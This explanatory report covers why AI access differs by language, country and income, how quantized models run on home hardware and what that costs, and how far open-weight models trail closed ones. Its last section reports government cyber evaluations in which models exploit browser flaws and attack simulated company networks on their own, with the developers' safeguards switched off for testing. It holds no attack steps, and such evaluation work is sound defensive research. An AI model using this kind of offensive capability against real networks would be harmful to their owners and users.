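Models learned from far more text in English than in Yoruba or Lao, and they still work better in some languages than in others. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published the model's scores on exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. GPT-5 answered about 91% correctly in Spanish, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba, a language with more than 40 million speakers, so it made about twice as many mistakes in Yoruba as in Spanish. Exam scores are also a poor guide to whether an answer sounds natural or fits local circumstances.

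Some languages also need more tokens for the same content, because developers build a model's vocabulary from the strings of letters that are common in their text. OpenAI showed in 2024 that a short greeting took 27 tokens in English and 159 in Telugu, an Indian language, with its older vocabulary, but 24 and 45 with the one it introduced for GPT-4o. An answer in Telugu used to cost nearly six times as much to generate as the same answer in English, and now costs about twice as much.

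AI seems to gain users when it handles their languages better. Microsoft gives this as one reason AI use grew faster in Asia in early 2026, with the largest gains in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. It also found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. Neither finding separates the effect of language from the effects of schooling or the kinds of jobs people do, but people have an obvious reason to stop using an app that answers poorly in their own language.

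### Countries without the main services

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and China's own filters also block it. Some people get around this with a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country. However, some services also require a foreign phone number or payment card, and OpenAI can close these users' accounts.

Most of these people can still use some model. China has Doubao and many other domestic assistants. DeepSeek's app is free and has been unusually popular in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where American services are restricted or absent. Companies also hold products back for legal reasons. Meta launched its assistant in the United States in September 2023 but didn't bring it to the European Union until March 2025, after a dispute with privacy regulators.

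### What a $20 plan costs

The table compares the $20 monthly price of ChatGPT Plus with each country's output per person, a rough stand-in for average income, using rounded World Bank figures for 2024.

| Country | Output per person per month | $20 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $7,200 | 0.3% |
| India | $225 | 9% |
| Malawi | $42 | 48% |

Even an American household living on $25,000 a year would spend only about 1% of its income on the plan. In Malawi, the same plan would cost nearly half of the average income, and most people there earn less than that. Local pricing helps in some places, such as India, where ChatGPT Go normally costs about $4.50, or 2% of average income.

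A free plan removes the $20 fee, but users still have to pay to get online. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data package typically costs 6.1% of average income, three times the 2% that ITU treats as affordable. For someone with Malawi's average income, 6.1% would be about $2.50 a month. Text chats use little data. If the app transfers 100 kilobytes for each question and answer, a thousand exchanges use 0.1 gigabytes, about 3% of the average monthly traffic on a mobile subscription in a low-income country. Talking to an assistant or sending it pictures uses much more.

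People can also avoid a subscription by paying per token. At Amazon's prices for Ergo, a thousand 300-word questions with 600-word answers cost about $2.80. An app maker could resell a model like this for a few dollars a month, but many people in poor countries have no card to pay with.

### A free model and the best model

Students in Lilongwe and Boston who use the free Gemini app get the same model, but since October 2026 it has been a weaker one than before. Rijo reports that from 9 October Google removed Flash and Pro from free accounts, leaving only Flash-Lite, the smallest model in the app. Four days later it released the stronger Gemini 4 Argon to consumers on paid plans only. Even paid plans did not initially include Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's most capable model, which Google first gave only to a group of trusted cybersecurity specialists.

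Free models improve over time because the cost of reaching a given score falls so quickly that companies can afford to give away abilities only paying customers had a year or two earlier. That is enough for someone who wants a letter explained or a fraction worked out. But a freelance programmer in Lagos who relies on a free model may still lose a job to a competitor with a $200-a-month plan, even if the free model is better than anything either of them had in 2024.

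## How a language model is made to run on a laptop, gaming card or phone

To run an open-weight model at home instead of on a company's servers, a person needs a machine with enough memory to hold the weights. That memory also has to be fast, because the machine reads the weights again for every token it writes. Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces both the memory needed and the amount of data read per token.

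### How much memory a model needs

A simple formula gives the size of a model's weights:

*memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8*

Developers have usually published weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, a phone model with 3 billion weights takes up 3 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 6 billion bytes, or 6 gigabytes, which is most of the memory in a good phone. At 4 bits, it takes up 1.5 gigabytes. A model with 32 billion weights needs 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, twice the memory of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card. At 4 bits, it needs 16 gigabytes, half the card's memory.

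| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB | 0.75 GB |
| 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 32 billion weights | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB | 8 GB |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion weights) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 700 GB |

Kimi K3 does not fit in a home computer's memory at any of these sizes. The file Moonshot AI published is 1.56 terabytes, and holding it would require the combined memory of 13 machines with 128 gigabytes each.

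The formula leaves out the key-value cache, which grows with the conversation. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B stores about 262 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number, so a conversation of 32,000 tokens adds 8.4 gigabytes. Storing the cache at 8 bits per number halves this. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) used 8-bit caches to fit texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens on gaming cards with 16 gigabytes of memory. They cite tests in which models with 8-bit caches kept more than 99% of their accuracy.

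### Quantization step by step

Quantization replaces each weight with a rounded number that takes fewer bits. In a simple version, the software does the following:

1. It divides the weights into small groups.
2. In each group, it finds the largest weight, ignoring minus signs, and divides it by the largest whole number the format allows. The result is the group's scale.
3. It divides every weight in the group by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number.
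4. It saves the whole numbers and the scale. To run the model, the software multiplies them to get approximate weights back.

Suppose a group of four weights is 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and −0.04. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, from −8 to 7, so the scale is the largest weight divided by 7, which is 0.10. Dividing the weights by 0.10 gives 7, −3.3, 1.2 and −0.4, which round to 7, −3, 1 and 0. Multiplying these by the scale gives approximate weights of 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. The table applies the same rule at 8 bits, where the largest whole number is 127, and at 2 bits, where it is 1.

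| Original weight | After 8 bits | After 4 bits | After 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.33 | −0.331 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.10 | 0 |
| −0.04 | −0.039 | 0 | 0 |

At 8 bits, the weights barely change. At 2 bits, three of the four disappear.

A single large weight can make the scale too coarse for the rest of its group. If this group also contained a weight of 7.0, the 4-bit scale would be 1.0, so 0.70 would become 1 and the other three weights would become 0. With smaller groups, a large weight affects fewer others, but storing a scale for each group takes up space. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes a common format with groups of 32 weights. With a 16-bit scale, a group takes 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. Newer formats combine groups into blocks of 256 weights and quantize the scales too.

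Other methods also account for how rounding affects the model's output. GPTQ, one of the best known, uses sample text to estimate which errors matter. As it rounds some weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to compensate.

### How much quality a model loses

Kurt quantized Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in 13 ways and tested each version on mathematics, common sense, instruction-following, general knowledge and truthfulness. The table shows four of the results and lists the mathematics test (GSM8K, a set of school word problems) separately.

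| Version | Size | Average of five tests | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 16.1 GB | 69.5 | 77.6 |
| 8 bits (Q8_0) | 8.5 GB | 69.4 | 77.5 |
| 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 4.9 GB | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| 3 bits (Q3_K_S) | 3.7 GB | 65.5 | 68.3 |

The 8-bit and 4-bit versions scored about as well as the original on these tests. One 5-bit version scored slightly higher than the original, so differences of half a point are probably noise. The smallest 3-bit version lost nine points in mathematics.

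Models that reason at length are more sensitive to quantization. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-weight reasoning model from the Qwen family in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*. At 4 bits, plain rounding lowered its average score across six reasoning benchmarks by 11.3 points, while four better methods lowered it by at most 1.8. At 3 bits, even the best method lowered it by 5.4 points. The tests used at most 100 questions per benchmark, so small differences mean little.

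The quantized models also tended to write longer reasoning. With the better 4-bit methods, the small Qwen model wrote 5–12% more reasoning tokens than the original, and with one 3-bit method it wrote almost four times as many. The extra tokens can cancel out the gain in speed. Hardware normally generates tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast with 4-bit weights, but on one benchmark the 4-bit model took 292 seconds and the original took 285. Rounding did much less damage to a larger Qwen model with 30 billion weights, which lost only 0.1 points with the best 3-bit method.

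Simple rounding fails at 2 bits. In *Beyond 4 bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 4 to 30 billion weights on multiple-choice and similar questions. The original models scored 71 to 73%, and the best 4-bit versions scored within 2.3 points of them. At 2 bits, models compressed with the standard methods scored about 29%, no better than guessing, and solved none of the mathematics and programming tasks.

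A codebook works better at this size. The software takes eight weights at a time and finds the closest match in a list of 65,536 typical combinations, instead of rounding each weight separately. Recording a position in this list takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight. With the best codebook method, the three models recovered to 63–66% on the questions. But on mathematics and programming, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini still dropped from 73 to 37, even with the most suitable sample text. The 30-billion-weight Qwen model kept its full score on those tasks, but in a separate test on harder mathematics it often got stuck repeating itself and fell from 72% to 41%.

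*Unfolding the Leech Lattice* (2026) reports a similar difference between 4 and 2 bits. On 2,280 exam questions, a 4-bit version lost 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and a 2-bit version lost 14.7. The 2-bit model did no better than guessing in abstract algebra and accounting but still answered at least 80% of European history questions correctly.

Someone whose device has limited memory can choose between a large model at low precision and a smaller one at higher precision. At 4 bits and above, the larger model is usually better, because going from 16 bits to 4 reduces accuracy only slightly. Below 4 bits, this advantage can disappear. In a rough comparison at about 2 gigabytes, based on Sukthanker and colleagues' results, Phi-4-mini at 4 bits scored 69% on the questions and Llama 3.1 8B at 2 bits scored 65%, although Llama was two points ahead before quantization.

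### Why memory speed limits a home computer

When one person uses a dense model, the machine has to read all the weights to write each token. This sets a maximum speed:

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

Memory bandwidth is how much data the processor can read from memory per second. The table applies the formula to four machines at 4 bits per weight.

| Machine | Bandwidth | Model | Read per token | Maximum speed |
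|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 1,800 GB/s | 32 billion weights | 16 GB | 112 tokens/s |
| Apple laptop with an M4 Max chip | 400 GB/s | 32 billion weights | 16 GB | 25 tokens/s |
| Ordinary laptop with DDR5 memory | 90 GB/s | 32 billion weights | 16 GB | 5.6 tokens/s |
| iPhone 15 Pro | 51 GB/s | 3 billion weights | 1.5 GB | 34 tokens/s |

Most people read about five tokens a second, so even the ordinary laptop can produce text as fast as they read if it has enough memory. But if a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the wait is at least half an hour on that laptop, nearly seven minutes on the Apple laptop and a minute and a half on the gaming card.

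The Apple laptop is faster than the ordinary one because its processor and graphics chip share one pool of fast memory, called unified memory, which can be much larger than a gaming card's memory. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calculates that an M4 Max can generate 10 to 11 tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model that takes up 38 gigabytes, too much for any single gaming card. An H100 data-centre chip would generate about 90 tokens a second, but it costs twenty times as much as the Apple device.

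A gaming card loses most of its speed when a model doesn't fit in its memory. Suppose 30 of those 38 gigabytes are on an RTX 5090 and the other 8 are in the computer's main memory. For each token, the card needs 17 milliseconds to read its part and the processor needs 89 milliseconds to read the rest, so the maximum speed is about 9 tokens a second. A card with the same bandwidth and enough memory for the whole model could reach 47.

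Real machines stay below these limits. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) collected speed tests by the review site StorageReview, which ran a dense Qwen model with 27 billion weights on four desktop machines. At about 4.9 bits per weight, the model takes up 16.5 gigabytes.

| Machine | One request | Eight requests at once, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C | 19.8 tokens/s | 35.4 tokens/s |
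| ASUS ProArt GR1X | 13.1 tokens/s | 40.0 tokens/s |
| MSI EdgeMesa N | 13.0 tokens/s | 39.8 tokens/s |
| Dell Pro Precision GB10 (64 GB) | 11.0 tokens/s | 35.3 tokens/s |

The Dell reads 273 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about 16.5 tokens a second, and it reached two thirds of that. The Corsair's graphics card reads 608 gigabytes a second and reached just over half of its limit of 37 tokens a second. The machines also have to read the cache and unpack the quantized weights, which probably explains part of the shortfall. StorageReview used different operating systems and settings, so small differences between the machines mean little. All four machines produced more text in total when handling eight requests at once, for the same reason that batching helps a data centre.

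Mixture-of-experts models suit home computers well because the machine reads only the weights it uses for each token. The 30-billion-weight Qwen model uses 3.3 billion per token. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 15 gigabytes, but the machine reads only about 1.7 gigabytes per token. The ordinary laptop can therefore generate at most about 54 tokens a second, compared with 6 for a dense model of the same size.

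Processing the prompt causes a different delay, which depends mainly on how fast the machine does arithmetic. A laptop that performs 20 trillion operations a second needs about 22 seconds to process 8,000 tokens with a dense 27-billion-weight model, and four and a half minutes for 100,000 tokens. Coding agents use long prompts, so they are much slower than short chats on a home machine.

### Software for running models at home

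Most people who run models at home use the free program llama.cpp, either directly or inside other software. The programmer Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023, shortly after Meta's LLaMA weights leaked, and it made the smaller LLaMA models usable on a MacBook. It runs on ordinary processors and graphics chips, and can split a model between them.

The software uses a file format called GGUF, which puts the weights, vocabulary and settings in one file. Volunteers and developers post GGUF versions of popular models on Hugging Face, often in a dozen sizes. The file names mostly describe the quantization. In "Q4_K_M", for example, the 4 stands for about 4 bits, the K for the newer formats with larger blocks, and the M for the medium-sized variant.

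Ollama and LM Studio set up llama.cpp for the user. Ollama downloads and starts a model with a single typed command and lets other programs on the computer send requests to it. LM Studio has a window where users can search for models, download them and chat with them. *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI* (Hunt, 2026) describes getting a model working on a laptop in about five minutes.

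Version 1.0 of llama.cpp came out in November 2026. According to Prakash (2026), in *Local AI Weekly #11*, it can store the cache in an 8-bit format and handles large mixture-of-experts models better when some of the experts have to stay in main memory. Prakash also recommends whichllm, which checks a computer's memory and bandwidth, lists the models that fit and estimates their speed.

### The machines of 2026 and the price of memory

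In 2026, computer makers began selling more machines designed to run models at home. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) points out that the best versions have 128 gigabytes of unified memory, whereas most laptops have 8 or 16. Computers with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip went on sale on 16 October, according to *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks* (Chiappetta, 2026). *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (Voltgrid News, 2026) compared desktop prices in the makers' American online shops on 28 November.

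| Machine with 128 GB | Chip | Storage | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMKtec EVO-X2 | AMD Strix Halo | 1 TB | $3,499.99 |
| Beelink GTR9 Pro 495 | AMD Strix Halo | 2 TB | $4,799 |
| ASUS Ascent GX10 (out of stock) | Nvidia GB10 | 1 TB | $5,999 |
| Microsoft Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | Nvidia RTX Spark | 2 TB | $5,999.99 |
| Dell Creator Edition | Nvidia RTX Spark | 2 TB | $7,590 |
| Dell Pro Precision | Nvidia GB10 | 2 TB | $7,901 |

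These machines have a lot of memory, but it is much slower than a gaming card's. With a dense 70-billion-weight model, a GB10 machine cannot exceed about 7 tokens a second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from 2025, has 117 billion weights and fits easily at 4 bits. It uses only 5.1 billion of those weights per token, so its limit at 4 bits is about 107 tokens a second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion weights, would need 142 gigabytes at 4 bits and fits only at about 3 bits.

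These machines are expensive partly because memory is expensive. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year surge* (2026) reports that makers of working memory earned nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipping only about 4% more. The average price therefore rose to about 4.5 times what it had been. Data centres are buying much of this memory to run AI, so the demand for memory that comes with cheap hosted models raises the cost of running a model at home.

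Laptop memory prices rose sixfold in the 12 months to September 2026, according to Morales (2026), in *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months*, and the laptop maker Schenker expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Hale (2026), in *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*, links the 20% fall in PC shipments over a year to memory prices. James (2026), in *RAM prices are crazy high*, expects makers to keep selling laptops with only 8 gigabytes of memory. On such a laptop, the 4.9-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 8B leaves about 3 gigabytes for the operating system and everything else, so a model with 3 or 4 billion weights is more realistic.

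Gaming cards are an alternative for people who care more about speed than model size. The RTX 5090 had a list price of about $2,000 in early 2025, and Epoch AI put it at under $2,500 later that year. Both figures predate the worst of the memory shortage and leave out the rest of the computer.

### The models built into phones

Many phone owners have a small language model on their device. Apple introduced one with about 3 billion weights in 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, a set of features for the iPhone 15 Pro and later iPhones. The model summarises notifications and rewrites text, and Apple's software sends harder requests to larger models on servers. Since 2025, other companies' apps have also been able to use the model without paying Apple per token or needing an internet connection.

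In 2024 Apple reported that its language model generated 30 tokens a second on an iPhone 15 Pro, using an average of 3.7 bits per weight. At that precision the phone reads about 1.4 gigabytes per token, so it can generate at most 37 tokens a second. Apple's software came close to that limit.

Apple went down to 2 bits per weight in 2025, although ordinary rounding to 2 bits ruins a model of this size. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports the perplexity of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B after rounding. A perplexity of 11 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely ones. GPTQ raised perplexity from 11 to 12 at about 4 bits, to 15 at 3 bits and to 358 at 2 bits. A newer method kept it to 23 at 2 bits, still twice the original. Apple avoided such a severe loss of quality by simulating the rounding during training, so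 that training could adjust the weights to compensate. This takes far more computing than rounding a finished model, but Apple does it once for hundreds of millions of phones.

Google put its first phone model, Gemini Nano, on the Pixel 8 Pro in 2023. It came in two sizes, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion weights, each weight stored in 4 bits. Google trained both by distillation from larger Gemini models. An Android service called AICore keeps one copy of the model on the phone for all apps to share, since separate copies would soon fill the memory. Google has used Gemini Nano to summarise recordings, suggest replies and warn people about possible scam calls.

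Phone makers choose small models because the model has to share memory with other apps, and because reading gigabytes of data every second drains the battery and heats up the phone.

### What a million tokens cost at home

The cost of a token at home depends mostly on how much someone uses the machine:

*cost per million tokens = price of the machine ÷ millions of tokens over its life + electricity for a million tokens*

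The Corsair machine is a useful example because StorageReview measured its speed and its $3,999.99 price is recent. At 19.8 tokens a second, it needs 14 hours to write a million tokens. If it draws 300 watts, it uses 4.2 kilowatt-hours in that time, which costs $0.51 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average American business rate that Knoop and Holtmann use. The figures in the table are for an owner who replaces the machine after two years, and they exclude the power it uses while idle.

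| Use | Tokens written per day | Hardware | Electricity | Total per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 answers of 600 words a day | 40,000 | $136.99 | $0.51 | $137.50 |
| Heavy use | 500,000 | $10.96 | $0.51 | $11.47 |
| One request at a time, day and night | 1.7 million | $3.20 | $0.51 | $3.71 |
| Eight requests at a time, day and night | 3.1 million | $1.79 | $0.28 | $2.07 |

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) lists OpenRouter prices for Qwen3.5-27B, an earlier model with the same number of weights. Hosts charged $1.56 per million tokens written and about 20 cents per million read. These prices are lower than the cost at home in every row of the table. The person who asks for 50 answers a day would pay a host about $46 over two years for the written tokens, instead of buying a $4,000 machine.

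A gaming card does better with heavy use. An RTX 5090 should generate about 65 tokens a second with this model if it reaches 60% of its limit. At the 2025 list price, with the whole computer drawing 500 watts, a million tokens would cost about $0.75 if the card ran day and night. But the owner would have to generate about 2.1 million tokens a day, or more than 2,600 answers of 600 words, for the card to become cheaper than the hosted model.

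People who already own a suitable computer pay only for the extra electricity. For the Qwen model on the Corsair machine, that is $0.51 per million tokens at the American rate and $1.14 at the European business average of 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, both below the hosted price. The home machine can also be cheaper for coding agents, because hosts charge for the tokens a model reads. If an agent reads 20 tokens for each one it writes, the reading adds $3.90 to the hosted price per million written tokens, before any discount for repeated text. At home, the same reading takes time but adds only the price of the electricity.

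Electricity alone can still cost more than a hosted model. Google's Gemma 4 31B on OpenRouter cost $0.40 per million tokens written. Gemma has slightly more weights than the Qwen model, so the Corsair would use about $0.59 of electricity to write a million tokens with it.

Hosts can charge so little because they batch many customers' requests and keep their chips busy around the clock. A company with enough work can do the same on consumer hardware. Knoop and Holtmann ran models with 8 to 27 billion weights on gaming cards and put the full cost at $0.02 to $0.09 per million tokens. At 30 million tokens a day, the amount 750 people would generate with 50 answers each, the cards paid for themselves in under four months.

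*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) reports an even lower cost for a small model on an RTX 5090 that rented for $0.37 an hour in May 2026. The card processed 17,700 tokens a second, which works out to $0.0058 per million tokens. One person running the 27-billion-weight model on the same rented card at 65 tokens a second would pay about $1.58 per million. Part of the difference is due to the larger model, but a single user also leaves most of the card's computing power idle.

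### Why people run models at home anyway

Ackerman argues that buying an expensive machine may make sense if subscription prices rise or usage limits shrink. A $20-a-month plan costs $480 over two years, far less than a new machine for local models. A $200-a-month plan costs $4,800 over the same period, more than the Corsair, but it includes stronger models than the Corsair can run. For most people, saving money is therefore a weak reason to buy such a machine.

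Privacy is a better reason to run a model locally. Lawyers, doctors and businesses can work on confidential documents without sending them to another company. They still have to check their settings, because some programs for local models, such as Ollama, also offer models on remote servers.

A local model works on a plane, in places with poor reception and when a provider's servers are down. It has no daily message limit, so someone can use it to sort thousands of files, although a slow machine may need all night for a job that a provider's servers would finish in minutes.

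The owner also decides when to change models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back for paying customers after complaints, and retired it from the app in February 2026. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using the same file as long as they have a computer that can run it. This is useful for researchers who need to repeat an experiment, and for companies that have tested a model carefully and don't want its behaviour to change. But the file doesn't improve, so an owner who wants a better model has to find and install it.

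## How far behind the best closed models the downloadable ones are

Downloadable models are nearly always weaker than the best closed ones, but the size of the gap depends on the machine running them. Companies with their own servers can run the largest open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by three to ten months, depending on the test. People with a gaming card or a laptop have to use much smaller models. The few measurements of these smaller models suggest a lag of six months to a year, and the lag is probably longer in everyday work.

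### How researchers calculate the lag

The lag for a given score is the time between two dates:

*lag = date an open-weight model first reached the score − date a closed model first reached it*

Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka compared the date its weights became public with the date the first closed model that scored at least as high became publicly available.

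| Open-weight model | Weights public | Closed model that got there first | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | GPT-4o | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1-preview | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

Raschka names the closed models in the last two rows of the table. In the first three, counting back from the release date gives the exact day OpenAI launched the model listed.

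The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

This method can measure the lag only for scores that open-weight models have already reached. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337. Nobody will know the lag for a score of 368 until an open-weight model reaches it.

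### Three to four months on general indexes

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of three months, or about 7 points, up to October 2025. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

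The extra month is weak evidence that the lag has grown, because Epoch AI rescored many models between the two estimates. For example, o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5 in the earlier data but is less than 3 points below it in the newer data.

The lag of any single model is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. Both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2) lie within that range, so Kimi K2.6's lag could be anywhere from eight months, at the bottom of the range, to none at the top. Some of this error probably affects all models alike, so the comparison may be more accurate than the range suggests, but an average over several releases is still more reliable.

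Other estimates are similar. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute cites external data that put the lag at four to eight months. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind.

### Why private tests show a longer lag

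Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions, according to a 2026 comparison that used nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, the comparison set score thresholds at regular intervals, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each one. This gave about 110 results. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

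The most likely explanation is that public test questions end up in training text, or that developers tune their models to well-known tests. Developers of closed models can do this too, but the results suggest that developers of open-weight models do it more.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar difference when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as closed models from two months earlier, but in CAISI's tests it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table shows four of the nine benchmarks.

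| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Practice AIME 2025 | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that

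*chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points make the odds of success ten times as high. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. Both models came out in the same month.

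Leaked questions may not explain the whole difference between public and private tests. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a host's faulty set-up can lower the scores. Faulty hosting doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model itself on cloud chips and first reproduced the developer's score on GPQA Diamond. Some private tests may also favour closed models. For example, OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and the ARC puzzles have passed through closed developers' APIs.

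The size of the gap also depends on the kind of task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 32% on one of CAISI's hacking tests, built from challenges on a university's training platform, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. Long tasks that need many correct steps in a row can still separate a good model from a much better one, but GPQA Diamond and the practice AIME no longer can, because all three models score close to the maximum on them.

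For someone choosing a model for new work, eight months is probably a better estimate of the lag than three or four. The lag for new work could be even longer, because closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models, but nobody has measured this well.

### Models that fit on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single RTX 5090 performed as well as the best closed models had 6 to 12 months earlier. One of them was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion weights, released on 29 July 2025. Epoch AI's data include its results on two sets of exam questions, Artificial Analysis's main index and a ranking based on users' votes. On the index, the first closed model to do as well was OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025. On the other three, it was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. The Qwen3 model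 was therefore six to eight months behind.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open-weight models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. This model must also be quantized, or compressed, to fit on the card, which adds a little more to the lag.

Epoch AI's newer data allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, has 35 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them per token, so it would take up about 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. It scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a level that o3 had passed ten months earlier, in April 2025. But the score's uncertainty range is 141.0 to 151.4, so the lag could be from a few months to more than a year. Epoch AI tested the version on Alibaba's servers, which may differ from the downloadable one.

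Kimi K2.5, a far larger model that Moonshot AI released a month earlier, scored 148.2 on this index, only about 3 points more than the small Qwen model. If small models are more closely tuned to benchmarks, the true difference is larger.

### Tests of hacking ability

Governments pay particular attention to the lag in hacking ability, because it limits how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability. AISI's first public analysis of this lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

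The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding flaws in websites or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The longer figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stops halfway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance,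 so they may be slightly more capable than these results indicate.

These results mostly compare open-weight models with closed models from before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. The next open-weight release to test was Kimi K3.

AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 together and published the results four days before Moonshot AI released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The exact ExploitBench scores in the table come from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

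| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none. AISI and CAISI had switched off the American companies' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not get the same results from those models.

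Kimi K3 still improved on GLM-5.2. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders and raises no alarms, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

The assessment does not give Kimi K3's lag in months. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 had caught up with GPT-5.5 by the time its weights came out, but its hacking results suggest it had not made the jump AISI saw in April. A general index can therefore be a poor guide to a particular ability.

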